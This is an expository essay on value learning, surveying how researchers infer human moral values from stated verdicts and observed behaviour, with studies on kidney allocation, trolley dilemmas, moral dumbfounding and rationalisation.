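# Learning Human Ethics from Stated Intuitions and Observed Behaviour

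## Judgements and behaviour as evidence of values

Value learning is the attempt to build computer systems that infer what people care about from evidence, instead of following rules that programmers write by hand. The evidence is mostly people's verdicts on moral cases and their actions. Few people could write down their ethics in enough detail to govern a machine, but most can say which of two acts is worse, and everyone acts. A system that learns from enough of these verdicts and actions may predict the next one very well. It is much less clear whether the system has then learned the person's values rather than their habits, slips and excuses, and the answer depends partly on what one takes a value to be.

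In this field, a value is usually a fact about a person's psychology, not about what is truly good. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. On this definition, people have values about things they have never considered. De Font-Reaulx says, for example, that he values the absence of scorpions from his bedroom, although he has never had to run from one.

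### A broken promise

Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, interviewed Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who studied how machines might learn human preferences. Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a friend's last-minute invitation to a party, and asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

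Suppose the person is Nora, and that a month ago her flatmate Sam broke the same promise in the same way. When Nora heard, she immediately felt that Sam had let her down. This was an intuition, a moral verdict that comes to mind without conscious reasoning from a principle. Then she learned that Sam's friend was moving abroad the next morning, thought it over, and decided that Sam had done nothing wrong. This was her judgement, the verdict she settled on. The two often coincide, because nothing disturbs the intuition. If a survey asked Nora about promises in general, she would give a stated principle, that people must keep them whatever comes up. By that principle Sam did wrong, although she has just excused him. Tonight Nora goes to the party herself, although nobody is moving abroad. This is an act, and neither her principle nor her judgement of Sam obviously justifies it.

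An observer can record Nora's intuition, judgement, principle and act, but has to infer what she values. Perhaps friendship has always mattered more to her than housework, and she picked up the talk about promises from her parents. Perhaps she minds only about leaving other people with extra work, and means to clean at six in the morning. Or perhaps she values reliability a good deal and was weak tonight. Each of these accounts fits at least some of the record.

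Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they value or would choose. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices, assuming that the choices serve the person's preferences. Each kind has its own family of learning methods.

### Learning from verdicts

The simplest way to learn from verdicts is to show people pairs of cases, ask which option they would choose, and fit a model that predicts the answers. Researchers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which also underlies much of the training of language models on human preferences. Every option *i* gets a positive score *p*, and the probability that a person picks A over B is *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). The odds of picking A are then simply *p*(A) / *p*(B). If the logarithm of each score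 is a weighted sum of the option's features, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the differences between the two options:

log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = w₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + w₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ is the amount of the first feature that A has, and w₁ is the weight that the feature carries.

Take a hospital with one kidney and two patients, and a model with two features. All the numbers are invented. Each year of life that the transplant would add has a weight of 0.1, and being on public assistance (living on state welfare payments) has a weight of −0.9. Patient A would gain 15 years and is on assistance. Patient B would gain 10 years and is not. The difference in score is

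0.1 × (15 − 10) − 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4

and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. The weights also imply a rate of exchange: public assistance counts against a patient as heavily as the loss of nine years of life. A would have to gain 19 years, nine more than B, to draw level.

A learner runs this computation backwards, searching for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, using choices from 289 people recruited online. The participants compared imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles. The profile of a young, healthy patient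 who rarely drank won 94.0% of its comparisons, and the opposite profile won 6.4%. Because the researchers pooled the answers, a probability in their model describes what a randomly chosen participant would do. A 40% probability of choosing one patient could mean that each person wavers, or that four people in ten firmly favour that patient.

Studies of this kind usually question people only once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes this one-time elicitation as the standard approach to building morally aligned AI. The approach assumes that people would give much the same answers a month later.

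### Learning from conduct

The other family of methods observes people's behaviour instead of asking them questions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the classic formulation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or act, and the machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour, assumes that it is good at collecting some reward, and searches for that reward function. Course slides from McGill University (2024) list modelling foraging bees and songbirds among the original motives, along with teaching machines by demonstration.

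Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning handles long sequences of them. A longer record can change what an observer infers. Someone who saw only a patient's hour in the dentist's chair would conclude that the patient likes drills, while someone who saw a year of the patient's behaviour could explain the visit by a dislike of drills and a stronger dislike of toothache.

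A reward function fits the observed behaviour if, in every situation, what the person does yields at least as much expected total reward as any alternative. A great many reward functions pass this test. One that gives zero to everything passes, because no act can then do better than any other. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they dealt with it by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour earns more expected reward than the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible way to choose a single reward function, but it is hardly evidence that people's values have this property.

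Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, applied the method to a recognisably moral choice. They had 300 adults in the United States play a cooking game in which two chefs in adjoining kitchens each earn points by delivering onion soup. One chef has to walk much further to get onions. The other can leave onions on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time and so reduces how much soup they can deliver. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers then inferred a reward function for each group. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in one's own pot, as expected from the aim of the game. The Latino group's function assigned a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the shared counter and to the other chef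 holding an onion.

So keystrokes alone, without a questionnaire, produced a number that stands for something like generosity. Group averages are a poor guide to any individual, since gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. It is also somewhat unclear what the number measures, because a reward for onions on the counter fits players who share for different reasons. The other chef, a computer program, displayed an exclamation mark as a call for help whenever it walked past the counter empty-handed. A player might share out of care for the other chef or just to make the exclamation mark go away. Participants whom the program had helped in the second round also shared more in the third, which looks more like returning a favour than a fixed taste for giving.

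People may be more generous in their answers than in their actions, since choosing between imaginary patients has no consequences for the participant, whereas someone who leaves an onion on the counter gives up soup. But judgements can cover cases that people never face in life, and so never show in their behaviour. Both methods require the learner to assume in advance how people's values produce the data. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher score, with some randomness. Inverse reinforcement learning, in its original form, assumes that they pursue their rewards without error, which is a problem in the case of Nora at the party.

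### Predicting, explaining and endorsing

A system that has learned from a person's verdicts might be able to predict their future verdicts, or it might have found what produces those verdicts or what the person would stand by after thinking it over. People easily confuse these three achievements. Only prediction is easy to check, because the researcher can hold back some of the cases and count how many the model gets right.

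High predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a model captures how people reach their verdicts. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a dozen kinds of model to individual people's choices about who should receive a kidney. In their first study, with 15 participants, a weighted sum of features predicted 90% of the choices held back for testing. A small neural network predicted 89%, and so did a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. These three models describe different processes, so they can hardly all be right about how a person decides.

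The same researchers ran a cleaner test on simulated judges, whose rules they had written themselves. One judge gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependants, and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added some random noise and picked the higher total. A weighted sum predicted 74% of this judge's choices. The researchers' model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, predicted 76%, and its curves showed the jumps at one dependant and at six years. Only the second model had found the rule, yet its advantage of two percentage points was about as much as accuracy varied from run to run. With real participants, nobody knows the true rule. For one of them, the model inferred that extra years of life count only when the patient has no dependants. This is plausible and matches the sort of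 shortcut people report in interviews, but the choices alone cannot confirm it.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five language models' ratings of a physician's character and motives with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people. In the story they rated, the physician discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' character ratings closely tracked those of the smaller group, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 across the four versions of the story, but their motive ratings did not. People in that group saw a physician who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept silent (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale) and as somewhat more hostile. Every model rated the physician who reported it as keener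 to help others, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

The correlation rests on only four averages, all five models date from 2025 or earlier, and ratings of motives do not show how people or models reach a verdict. Even so, anyone who checked only the character ratings would have concluded that the models evaluated the physician as people do.

Suppose the invented weight of −0.9 for public assistance perfectly predicts a judge's choices. She may think that people on public assistance deserve less. Or she may only want to avoid wasting the kidney, and believe that they cannot afford the drugs that keep a transplant working. Both explanations predict the same choices until someone tells her that the hospital pays for the drugs. She would then drop the penalty if she cared only about waste, but keep it if she thought these patients deserved less.

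Even a correct explanation would not show whether the kidney judge endorses what it describes. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of a person who values smoking because they falsely believe that it does almost no harm, and who would not smoke without that belief. An observer can predict that this person will buy cigarettes, and can explain it completely by the pleasure and the false belief, but this does not settle whether a helpful machine should fetch the cigarettes. The kidney judge might likewise disown the −0.9 on seeing it written down. Freedman and colleagues gave endorsement a modest role. Before collecting any choices, they asked a separate group of 100 people which attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to take into account, and built their patient profiles only from the attributes most often named as acceptable.

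### When the system acts on what it has learned

A model that misdescribes the values behind people's survey answers does little harm while it is only used to predict those answers. It can do more harm once a machine uses it to make choices, because the machine may then search for options unlike anything in the data.

In the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, the top patient profile scored 1. The runner-up, a young patient who rarely drinks and has skin cancer in remission, scored 0.236. This gap is fine as a prediction. By the formula, it means that a participant picks the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. But a machine that treated the scores as amounts of moral importance and maximised their sum would give one kidney to the top patient rather than save four patients like the runner-up, whose scores add up to 0.945. No participant expressed that view, since every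 question compared one patient with one other.

The researchers noted that the scores do not make one patient four times as important as another, and they used them only to break ties in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores to choose among equally large solutions. In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match, the same share as without the scores, but patients with the top-ranked profile now found one nearly twice as often as those with the bottom-ranked profile. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed almost nothing. Breaking ties therefore required only the ranking, which the data supported.

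Alignment researchers distinguish between narrow and ambitious value learning, which Paul Christiano describes as two ends of a spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow value learner learns the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious value learner tries to learn what she wants over the very long term, well enough to carry on without her, and it may pursue quite different goals from hers along the way if it calculates that they serve her better. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* draws the line a little differently, by whether the system has to behave well only in a limited domain or in situations that nobody has met before. Shah counts most work on inverse reinforcement learning as narrow, since much of it aims to imitate a demonstrator.

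Prediction can achieve much of the narrow aim. A system that schedules meetings as its user would, or sorts routine kidney cases as the committee would, can be useful without any theory of why they make those choices. At best it will perform roughly as well as people do, mistakes included, unless people also judge its output, since they can often recognise a better result than they could produce. The ambitious aim is to do better than people by their own standards, which a machine cannot do by copying them. Shah argues in a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* that it needs a good model of people's mistakes so that it can avoid them. It would have to know whether Nora's evening was a lapse, and an impossibility theorem rules out inferring that from her behaviour alone.

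Christiano thinks researchers have dismissed the narrow approach too quickly. People have clear and fairly stable intermediate goals, such as staying in control of the machines they use and understanding their own wants better. A machine could use all its ingenuity to serve these goals without first settling what a good future looks like. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, and leave the large questions to that deliberation. He concedes that a sufficiently clever machine will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of, and that correcting errors its user can easily recognise is poor preparation for judging such plans. Shah's distinction between the narrow and ambitious approaches adds another difficulty. The wider the domain in which a narrow learner has to behave well, the closer its task comes to the ambitious one, and a system that manages someone's life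 goals already has a task close to the ambitious one.

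## Values people hold but cannot put into words

Asking people what they value only works if they can put it into words. A tacit value shapes a person's verdicts or conduct even though the person cannot state it. Suppose that over a year Nora gets annoyed with Sam whenever he breaks a promise and leaves somebody else with extra work, but never when his broken promises don't have that effect. If a friend asks why, she says that people must keep their promises. That doesn't fit her verdicts, since she lets many of Sam's broken promises pass. Her actual rule is something like "don't leave your mess for others", but she has never put it that way.

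To show that Nora has this value, an observer would have to establish that her verdicts follow the pattern across many cases and that she fails to state the pattern when given a fair chance. The cases must include pairs that differ only in whether someone ends up with extra work, because otherwise some other feature might explain her verdicts. When someone shows her the pattern, she may recognise it as what she cared about all along, or she may find it petty and disown it. Disowning it would not make the pattern disappear, but it would be a reason to doubt that a machine acting for her should follow it.

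### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested for patterns of this kind with pairs of stories that differ in one feature. Visitors to a website read 32 stories and rated what the main character did from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one set of stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

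- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it and the five survive.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, and doesn't.
- Frank pushes the man off with his hands.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and the same lever happens to drop the man in front of it there.

Comparing Evan with Jeff tests whether people think it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. Comparing Evan with Frank tests whether they think physical contact makes harm worse. Comparing Evan with Dennis tests whether they think it worse to harm someone as a means to a goal than as a side effect of pursuing it, a principle philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. The researchers built six pairs for each principle. Across 332 people, the average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs,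 and 17 of the differences were statistically significant.

The researchers then showed participants some of the story pairs on which their ratings had followed a principle, and asked them why they had rated the two stories differently. An explanation counted as adequate if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if the researchers had a different one in mind. The percentages below are shares of the 526 explanations, not of participants, because each participant could explain up to five pairs.

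| Principle tested by Cushman and colleagues | Rating gap in the boxcar stories | Adequate explanations | Unsure how to explain | Saw no moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting is worse than failing to act | 0.70 | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 1.07 | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than as a side effect | 0.50 | 32% | 22% | 17% |

The distinction between means and side effects comes closest to a tacit value. People's ratings followed it, but fewer than a third of their explanations could account for the ratings. In 29% of the explanations, people said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or appealed to facts that were not in the story. The researchers suspect that people made up some of these explanations on the spot. Several of the same stories also appeared in the other comparisons, so the stories themselves probably did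 not cause the poor explanations.

By contrast, people could often name physical contact as a factor in their judgments, but many then rejected it. One participant reported being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". A learner that sees only ratings would miss this rejection. A model with one weight per feature, fitted to the boxcar stories, would make contact count about twice as much as the difference between means and side effects. It would predict the ratings well, but a machine that acted on it might cause more deaths by pulling a lever to avoid killing one person by hand, which the participant who felt fooled would probably not want.

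Most people could state the action principle, but this does not show that they had consciously used it in their judgments, because they may have worked it out only when the researchers asked. As Cushman and colleagues acknowledge, their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

A more serious limitation is that the patterns are averages over the whole group. In the comparison of Evan with Dennis, the standard deviation of the gap was 1.68 points, more than three times the average gap, so many people evidently rated the two stories the same or in the opposite order. Someone who followed the principle once may have done so by accident, in which case "I clicked the wrong button" could be true. The researchers repeated their analysis with an allowance for the size of the rating gap, and people still explained some principles much better than others, so accidents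 can't account for everything. But attributing a tacit value to Nora would require her own ratings on many such pairs.

### Moral judgement as a grammar

Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but very few can state the rule. The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail thinks moral judgement works in much the same way. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he uses concepts and models from linguistics to describe the principles behind people's moral intuitions and to ask where those principles come from. His view would explain why people distinguish means from side effects without being able to state the distinction.

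Linguists distinguish competence, the rules a speaker has internalised, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know the rules of English. Similarly, a person's moral competence would be their underlying moral rules, and their performance would be the verdicts they give, including any given at the end of a long questionnaire or after misreading a trolley problem.

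This idea is attractive to anyone building a value learner because it defines a mistaken verdict as one that departs from the person's own rules. The learner could collect many verdicts, look for a compact set of rules that generates most of them, and treat the rest as mistakes.

It is hard to decide which verdicts are slips. People judge harm by contact more harshly than harm without it in story after story, so the contact principle looks like part of their competence, but many of them reject it on reflection, which makes it look like an error. A linguist would count it as competence, since a grammar describes the regularities in speakers' judgements, and speakers may follow a rule they think is silly. The analogy with grammar fails because a sentence that all speakers of a dialect accept is grammatical in that dialect, while a community whose members all accept slavery can still be wrong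 about it. Some of those members may later be horrified by what they used to think, and a complete grammar of their earlier verdicts would include the rules they later rejected.

Other critics doubt that a specifically moral grammar exists. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect people's non-moral representations of events. Their evidence suggests that these representations produce the pattern in moral verdicts. For example, if people see Evan, who pulls a lever, as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff, who leaves one alone, they may hold no principle about actions and omissions. They may think only that it is bad to cause a death. A learner that concluded they value the distinction for its own sake would then be mistaking how they see events for something they care about.

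Cushman and colleagues also object to the idea of a single mechanism. They think several systems contribute to moral judgement, because people can state some principles and not others. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) goes further and suggests that people construct at least some verdicts on the spot, because its experiments found that moral judgements can completely reverse when the task changes.

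Researchers also dispute whether moral rules are innate. *A Science of Morality?*, a review of Marc Hauser's book *Moral Minds*, quotes his thesis that humans evolved a moral instinct that rests on "an unconscious grammar of action". Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, replies that the evidence for an innate morality is unpersuasive. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some patterns in people's verdicts are in place by early childhood, though children have also learned a good deal by then. The dispute matters little for value learning, because people can also be unable to state rules they have learned, as English speakers are with the order of adjectives.

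### Moral dumbfounding

Mikhail assumes a rule behind the verdict, even if the person can't state it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt drew a different conclusion from people's failure to explain their moral verdicts. He argued that these verdicts usually come from quick, automatic intuitions, often with a flash of feeling, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a Lund University psychology report. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how students at the University of Virginia discussed whether a man called Heinz may steal to save his wife's life, a case the researchers expected them to reason about calmly. The students also heard a story about cannibalism and one about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on holiday. Julie and Mark use two forms of contraception,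 enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Finally, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited the students to drink it, and also invited them to sign away their souls.

The interviewer challenged whatever reasons the students gave. If they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. At first 20% said what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some seemed flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded".

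Moral dumbfounding became one of the most widely discussed findings in moral psychology, despite little evidence. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out that the study behind it had a final sample of 30 people, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and did not include the number of participants who counted as dumbfounded.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the participants had good reasons, which the interviewer had ruled out. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that the siblings and those close to them would suffer no bad consequences (20).

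The same researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told them that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of those who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a prepared list fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet when asked what they believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those confronted with this inconsistency said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. Some had even withdrawn the objection that the siblings *could* have come to harm. That objection holds even if no harm occurred, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still taken a serious risk.

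In their third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. This left 14 people, four of whom had disapproved of the siblings. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another gave up her view that only harm makes such acts wrong, and a third said he had only been reporting the prevailing norm. The fourth still disapproved and could not or would not resolve the inconsistency, so the rate of dumbfounding was about 2% of the 53 students.

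McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that people's agreement with a reason does not show that they based their judgement on it. They imagine two friends deciding whether to go for a swim. One doesn't want to because of the effort of changing and drying off. When the other adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, the first says "Yeah exactly!", but the competition played no part in his decision. They also found evidence for this in their largest study, where 125 of the 502 people recruited online saw nothing wrong in what Julie and Mark did, yet 66 of those 125 endorsed one of the beliefs that Royzman and colleagues had counted as a reason to condemn it.

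So McHugh and colleagues credited people with a reason only if they had also mentioned it unprompted. For reasons about harm, people also had to apply the same principle to other risky activities, such as boxing and contact sports. By this standard, 345 of the 502 participants lacked a reason, and 69 of them (20%) chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". By the standard of Royzman and colleagues, only 84 lacked a reason, and 9 of them, again about 2% of the whole sample, chose that answer.

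Neither standard is satisfactory. The first counts reasons that may have played no part in people's verdicts, while the second excludes reasons that may well have influenced those verdicts, because someone can think that the siblings will regret what they did without thinking that boxing is wrong. In an earlier study of 111 people, only one applied the harm principle as consistently as the researchers required. The true rate of dumbfounding probably lies between the rates these two standards give, and it depends on what counts as having a reason.

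It is fairly clear that a minority of people will maintain a verdict while admitting that they have no reason for it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, recorded such admissions at rates of 17% in interviews and 16% and 20% in two computer tasks. People also make these admissions outside the United States and Europe, and about cases that involve no taboo. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found that 18% of 181 Indian participants made one about Julie and Mark, and 26% made one about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Both papers counted all such admissions, including those from people who might have had unspoken reasons.

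Some failures to put a value into words may be temporary. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, a preregistered study of 1,686 people, found that participants under extra mental load gave fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts did not change. A person who can't state a value while distracted may be able to state it when they can concentrate, so a single failed explanation is not enough to call the value tacit.

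Dumbfounding is poor evidence of tacit values, for a reason Cushman and colleagues gave in 2006. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark can state the rule they are following, that siblings must not have sex with each other, but cannot justify it. Participants who explained their ratings by the difference between acting and failing to act might have been just as stuck if asked why that difference matters. Most chains of justification run out somewhere, and this does not show whether a hidden principle lies at the end of them.

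### Repugnance as wisdom and as prejudice

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a 1997 essay against human cloning, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included revulsion at incest and at eating human flesh, much the same reactions that Haidt had in mind. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. But he doubted that any argument could fully account for the horror of acts like incest, and he denied that this makes the revulsion ethically suspect.

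His critics replied that people have felt the same certainty about things that were not wrong. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), stressed that societies have often directed disgust at groups such as Jews, women and gay people. Those who felt this disgust thought they could see that something was wrong, and did not experience it as prejudice.

Imagine two people in the 1950s. Ada is revolted by a man who digs up unclaimed bodies and sells them as curiosities. Bert is revolted by a marriage between a black man and a white woman. Each gives the same verdict every time such a case comes up, says "it's just wrong" when asked why, and doesn't give way in an argument. In a model fitted to their verdicts, each revulsion appears as a large negative weight on some feature of the case.

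Controlled pairs of cases would help to identify the feature behind each verdict. They might show that Bert's depends on the husband's skin colour and Ada's on what happens to the dead. But this counts against Bert only for someone who already thinks that skin colour is irrelevant. Bert might be ashamed if he were shown the pattern, but plenty of people in the 1950s would have endorsed it. Ada, meanwhile, might give in to a clever interviewer who pointed out that the dead feel nothing, much as the students in the study by Royzman and colleagues gave up objections that they still believed. A learner that discarded every verdict its owner could not defend might well discard Ada's and keep Bert's.

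Researchers have struggled to show that disgust produces moral verdicts, which weakens the case for having the learner discount verdicts that seem to come from it. *Moral judgment as information processing* cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies in which researchers induced disgust in people before they made moral judgements. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it vanished after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, participants who felt more disgust at Julie and Mark were more likely to disapprove, but disgust no longer predicted disapproval once the analysis accounted for whether participants expected the relationship to suffer. With only 53 participants, this study is far from conclusive, but disgust may often accompany a verdict that has another source.

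Disgust can also affect judgements to which it seems irrelevant. In four experiments, *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* found that people attribute worse moral character to someone with habits that many find disgusting than to someone more ordinary. A learner trained on such ratings would learn to treat unpleasant habits as a sign of bad character.

A better-equipped learner could give Bert new information, as with the kidney judge, and see whether he changes his mind. This would expose a revulsion based on a false belief, such as that the children of mixed marriages suffer. If Bert has no such belief and simply finds the marriage repugnant, his answers will have the same form as Ada's.

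## Reasons and rationalisations

Ada and Bert could only say "it's just wrong", but most people can give a reason for a moral verdict when asked. That reason may not reflect their values, because people can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the verdict. A rationalisation is a stated reason that did not produce the verdict or act it is meant to explain.

Suppose on the morning after the party, Nora tells Sam she went because her friend had sounded lonely on the phone. If she knows she only wanted to dance, she is lying. If she wanted to dance but was also worried about her friend, her report is incomplete. The reason she gives is real, and a learner would go wrong only by treating it as her only reason. If her friend's loneliness played no part in her decision, but she now believes it did, she is rationalising.

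Nora may then start to act on the reason she gave. After telling Sam about her lonely friend, she might begin to look out for her friend, and a month later give up a concert to keep him company. His loneliness explains why she missed the concert, but not why she went to the party. The same reason can therefore be a rationalisation of one act and the cause of another. It can also be a good reason in either case, since a friend's loneliness might justify going to a party even if Nora never thought of it at the time.

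Sam can't tell from Nora's words which of these is true, and Nora may not know either. Psychologists have disagreed for about fifty years over how often people are in her position.

### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

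People also credit influences that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

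A more obviously moral example comes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. The more people who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them is to go and help. Latané and Darley asked participants about this in every way they could think of, both subtly and bluntly, and the participants kept saying that the other people had not influenced them.

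Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. If so, an outsider from the same culture should answer just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, or mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how each factor had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect the judgements.

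For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The correlations compare average reports with average effects for just five facts, so they can't show whether the readers put off by the spilled coffee were the ones who said so. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

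*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and that people can be expected to introspect only on the process. A shopper might say she chose the right-hand pair of stockings because it felt smoother. That could be true even if it felt smoother only because she touched it last. Her report would then leave out a cause without being a rationalisation. It would also be a good guide to her values, since she wants smooth stockings and presumably doesn't care where they lie on the table.

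In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a way to collect explanations that can't be right. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

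The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed opposite versions of some statements, such as one with "permitted" in place of "forbidden". The participants' ratings stayed in place. The experimenter then asked them to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of those answers now meant the opposite of what the participants had marked.

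Participants noticed only 47% of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers marked 1 or 9.

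Researchers call this failure choice blindness and first found it with photographs. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

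The participants' arguments for the reversed statements can't explain their original ratings, so as explanations they are rationalisations. But they can still be evidence of what people value. Someone who marks 7 for forbidding government surveillance may care about both privacy and safety. If she argues for safety after her statement is reversed, that is some evidence that safety matters to her. Hall and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that people who miss a reversal are open to both sides of a complicated question.

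The experimenter also summed up each reversed answer in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?", which may have encouraged participants to accept the reversal. But correcting a mistake on a form is hardly embarrassing, and the researchers had told participants that nobody would judge their opinions.

### Evidence that people know their reasons

People can meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a person's report must be more accurate than an outsider's. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies with a total of 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how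 they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

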